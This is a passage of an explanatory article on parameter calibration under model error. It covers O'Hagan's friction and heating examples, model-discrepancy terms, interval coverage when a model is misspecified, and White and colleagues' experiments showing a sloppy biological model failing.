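| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
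| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The estimate of 0.656 was closest to the truth by luck. With 91 readings over the same range, the estimate moved away from the truth to 0.611.

Suppose one laboratory takes 91 readings at low effort and another takes 91 at high effort. Their estimates, 0.611 and 0.528, differ by almost four times their combined standard error. If each took a hundred times as many readings, the difference would be about 34 combined standard errors. Both laboratories would be wrong about the efficiency, even though neither had made a mistake in its measurements or arithmetic.

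In theory β is the machine's efficiency before friction matters, but the analyst has estimated the slope of the best line over a particular range of efforts, and that slope differs from range to range. This matters if someone wants to know the efficiency itself or use the slope at other efforts. It does no harm if β is only adjusted to make the line predict well within the range that was fitted.

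O'Hagan's second example is closer to a forecast. Someone puts an object into a hot liquid that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools down. The model has a heating rate and a cooling rate, but its cooling curve has slightly the wrong shape. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 readings from each of three periods:

| Period of the readings | Heating rate | Peak temperature | Time of the peak |
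|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 (0.11) | 19.42 (1.55) | 5.00 (0.47) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) | 3.61 (0.13) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 (0.19) | 11.85 (0.08) | 2.52 (0.04) |
| True value | 10 | 12.17 | 2.24 |

The earliest readings gave the best heating rate but the worst forecast of the peak; that forecast was almost five standard errors too high. The readings that covered the peak gave its height to within 3% but put the heating rate 28% too high. The best data to use therefore depend on which number the analyst wants.

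### A separate term for the model's error

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed including the model's error in the fit. For the machine, the equation becomes

reading = β × effort + δ(effort) + noise

Here δ is an unknown smooth curve, the gap between the straight line and the real machine. The analyst needs a prior for δ, usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Under this prior, neighbouring efforts have similar errors, and the error at each effort averages zero across the curves.

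The new term stops the analyst from becoming ever more certain of a wrong number. O'Hagan reports that the range for β became much wider and did not get worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list the estimates from the 2014 study, which used efforts from 0.2 to 4. The estimates were 0.535 with 31 readings and 0.533 with 61, both further from the true value of 0.65 than the straight line's 0.566.

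The difficulty is that any β can fit perfectly if δ makes up the difference. Two of the possibilities are:

| Effort | Real output | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.069 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.082 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.033 |

Both columns reproduce the real output exactly, so no number of readings can distinguish them, and the choice depends on the prior. The prior favours small errors that average zero, as in the last column, but the true errors are all negative and keep growing.

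Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan therefore built some facts about friction into the prior. They required the model's error to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 with 31 readings and 0.638 with 61. The two concluded that only realistic priors on the model's error recover the true parameter.

The simple error term was enough to predict the output at new efforts within the measured range. The prediction at an effort of 1.5 was right and improved with more data, but more data did not help at an effort of 6 because every reading came from efforts of 4 or less. O'Hagan points out that extrapolating requires knowledge of how the error behaves outside the data, which is even harder to get.

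Li and Xiong ask for less detailed knowledge. Their 2022 method splits the gap into a part that comes from the model's faults and a part that comes from a wrong parameter value. The analyst has to state the average of the first part over some range. Their results for the machine show how much depends on that statement:

- If the average error over all efforts from 0.2 to 4 is zero, β is 0.574.
- If it is zero over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters little, β is 0.628.
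- If the analyst supplies the exact average error, β is 0.650.

The last result assumes knowledge that would nearly answer the question by itself. The second is more practical, because someone can know that friction is small at low effort without knowing its size. The same reasoning helps with a falling ball. If the model ignores air resistance, the best fit to the first second of the fall gives 7.41 for gravity, when the true value in the example is 10. Assuming the model is right on average during the first half second raises the estimate to 8.94.

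Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extended the method to handle model errors with more complicated shapes. They used it to predict how mirrors in chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in their data, and it did much better than existing methods. The analyst still has to set the average error over chosen ranges beforehand.

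### How often the intervals miss

When the model is wrong, an interval's coverage depends on what the interval is supposed to contain. The sandwich estimator gives the right standard error for the scatter of estimates even under a wrong model. In *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models* (2026), simulations with a deliberately wrong model and 20,000 observations gave 95% intervals that contained the pseudo-true value 94 or 95% of the time. For the machine, that would be like intervals that reliably contain 0.566 but almost never contain 0.65.

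When intervals are meant to contain the true value, their coverage falls if the model is wrong. In *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, Nachman and Thaler (2026) fitted an average to data that scattered 30% more than their model assumed. Their 68% intervals contained the true average only about 56% of the time, even though the estimates were unbiased, because the model's assumed noise was wrong.

*Position* (2025) describes simulations in which the fitted model lacked one of the variables that had produced the data. A standard Bayesian method fell short of the intended 90% coverage for predictions. A recalibrated version reached 90% when the missing variable had a small effect, but not when its effect was three times as large, partly because of numerical problems.

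A slightly wrong model can reduce coverage more than an obviously wrong one. *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) tested a method that blends a model's prediction for each point with the raw observation. In four of five settings, coverage fell as the model's error at a point grew. In the fifth, the model was so far off overall that the method gave it little weight, and coverage stayed near 95%.

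Nachman and Thaler propose widening the interval by a factor of √γ, where γ measures how badly the best fit disagrees with the data and is about 1 for a correct model. If the model is wrong, γ eventually grows in proportion to the amount of data, so the interval stops shrinking.

The test used simulated particle collisions in which the strong coupling constant, the strength of the force that binds quarks, was 0.16. Two other settings in the fitted model were wrong, so the estimate was about 0.156, and the ordinary interval shrank around that value as events were added. With 25,000 events, γ was about 52, which made the new interval seven times as wide as the ordinary one. The new interval contained 0.16.

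This protection works only after the misfit becomes visible. Nachman and Thaler acknowledge that with little data, γ stays near 1 and the interval is the ordinary one. This is the case for the machine with 31 readings. With a sloppy model, γ can stay near 1 much longer as data accumulate, because changes in its loose parameters can mask a misfit.

An analyst might set a limit on the model's total error in advance and keep every parameter value whose error is below it. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) shows that this range can narrow as the model gets worse, because even the best fit then has an error close to the limit, and few other values stay below it. The paper proposes intervals that widen instead.

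### Experiments that made the model fail

The claim that five well-chosen experiments could determine every rate in the PC12 cell-signalling model assumed that the model's equations were right. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) tested what happens if the equations are slightly wrong.

The model's formula for the speed of an enzyme is a shortcut. It leaves out the step in which the enzyme and its target protein bind to each other. White and colleagues built a richer model that includes this step for every reaction and has 70 parameters instead of 48. Nobody had carried out the five experiments, so they used the richer model in place of real cells:

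1. They simulated the original experiments with the 48-parameter model, added noise, and fitted the richer model to the results.
2. They used the fitted richer model to simulate the five new experiments, again with noise, which gave 7,000 data points.
3. They fitted the 48-parameter model to these new data.

They also chose the richer model's parameters to keep the shortcut's error to no more than 10% for any single reaction. They therefore had no warning that the simpler model would fail.

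If the 48-parameter model had been adequate, its loss would have been about 7,000, with each gap measured in units of the noise. It was typically over 100,000 and never below 96,000. White and colleagues convert this into f, the size of the model's error relative to the measurement noise:

loss ÷ (data points − parameters) = 1 + f²

Here f was 3.7, so the total error was √(1 + 3.7²), or 3.8 times the measurement error. The simulated measurements had an error of 10% of full activity, so the total error was nearly 40%. A band of 40% on either side of a prediction covers most of the range from inactive to fully active, so the model could no longer predict anything useful.

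Meanwhile the parameters looked much better. The original data had left some rates uncertain by a factor of a million, and after the five experiments the calculated errors were below 40%. Even that figure is doubtful, because the calculation treats the model's error as independent random noise at each data point, but the misfits ran along whole time courses, as White and colleagues point out. Like friction in the machine, such errors do not average out.

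The model failed because the new experiments pinned down its loose parameters and made the missing binding steps matter. In the original experiments, those steps had little visible effect, and the loose parameters could shift to compensate for whatever effect they had. In the new experiments, about 60 combinations of the richer model's parameters had effects larger than the noise, and a model with 48 parameters could not reproduce them all.

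The second test used real animals. Radiation kills cells in the lining of the gut, and the surviving cells repair some of their damage between doses. Earlier experiments on mice had shown that a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the reverse order. A six-parameter model of DNA repair reproduced this difference when fitted to 19 experiments, with f at 0.76 ± 0.41, but its parameters were very uncertain.

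White and colleagues searched 21,870 possible experiments for the ones that would constrain the parameters best. They ran nine new experiments and repeated seven. When they fitted the model to all 35 experiments, f rose to 2.0 ± 0.33, and the model could no longer predict the effect of dose order that it had reproduced before.

They suggest that cells repair DNA at several rates, but the model has only one. The repair half-time that best fitted the first experiments was shorter than the real, composite half-time. As with the machine's efficiency, the value describes the cells under one set of conditions, and spacing the doses differently would give another.

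### Simpler and richer models

White and colleagues advise comparing a series of models with different amounts of detail instead of trying to determine every parameter in a single model. For the original PC12 data, an 18-parameter version is enough. Its eigenvalues span fewer than four orders of magnitude, and all of them are large enough for the data to determine the parameters. More detailed versions add parameter combinations that the data constrain less and less, until the eigenvalues span more than 16 orders of magnitude.

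Someone could still argue that better experiments are sufficient because the failure was useful. The five experiments revealed a missing mechanism, and the time courses with the worst fits suggest where to look for it. A researcher can add the missing steps and design new experiments for the improved model. White and colleagues agree that misfits can lead to new hypotheses, but the 70-parameter model still had loose parameter combinations after the five experiments. It would need another round, which might expose another omission.

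The disagreement is about whether the process ends. In some systems a clear gap separates the details that matter from those that don't. The ideal gas law predicts pressure very well without tracking the random fluctuations of molecules, because those fluctuations are tiny in any ordinary container. In such a system, experiments can determine every parameter of a simple model. White and colleagues suspect that many biological systems have no such gap, so every model of them omits something that a new experiment could make important. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from two systems, one of them simulated.

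Their advice is still safer when nobody knows whether there is a gap. If an 18-parameter and a 48-parameter model agree on a prediction, the extra detail doesn't affect it, though both models could lack the same mechanism. If they disagree, an experiment that tests the prediction is more useful than one that narrows a parameter in either model.

According to *Simulating is not always understanding*, simulations of whole cells take many of their parameter values from related organisms or other experimental conditions. If the original fit used a simplified model, the borrowed value carries that model's error, which its published standard error does not include.
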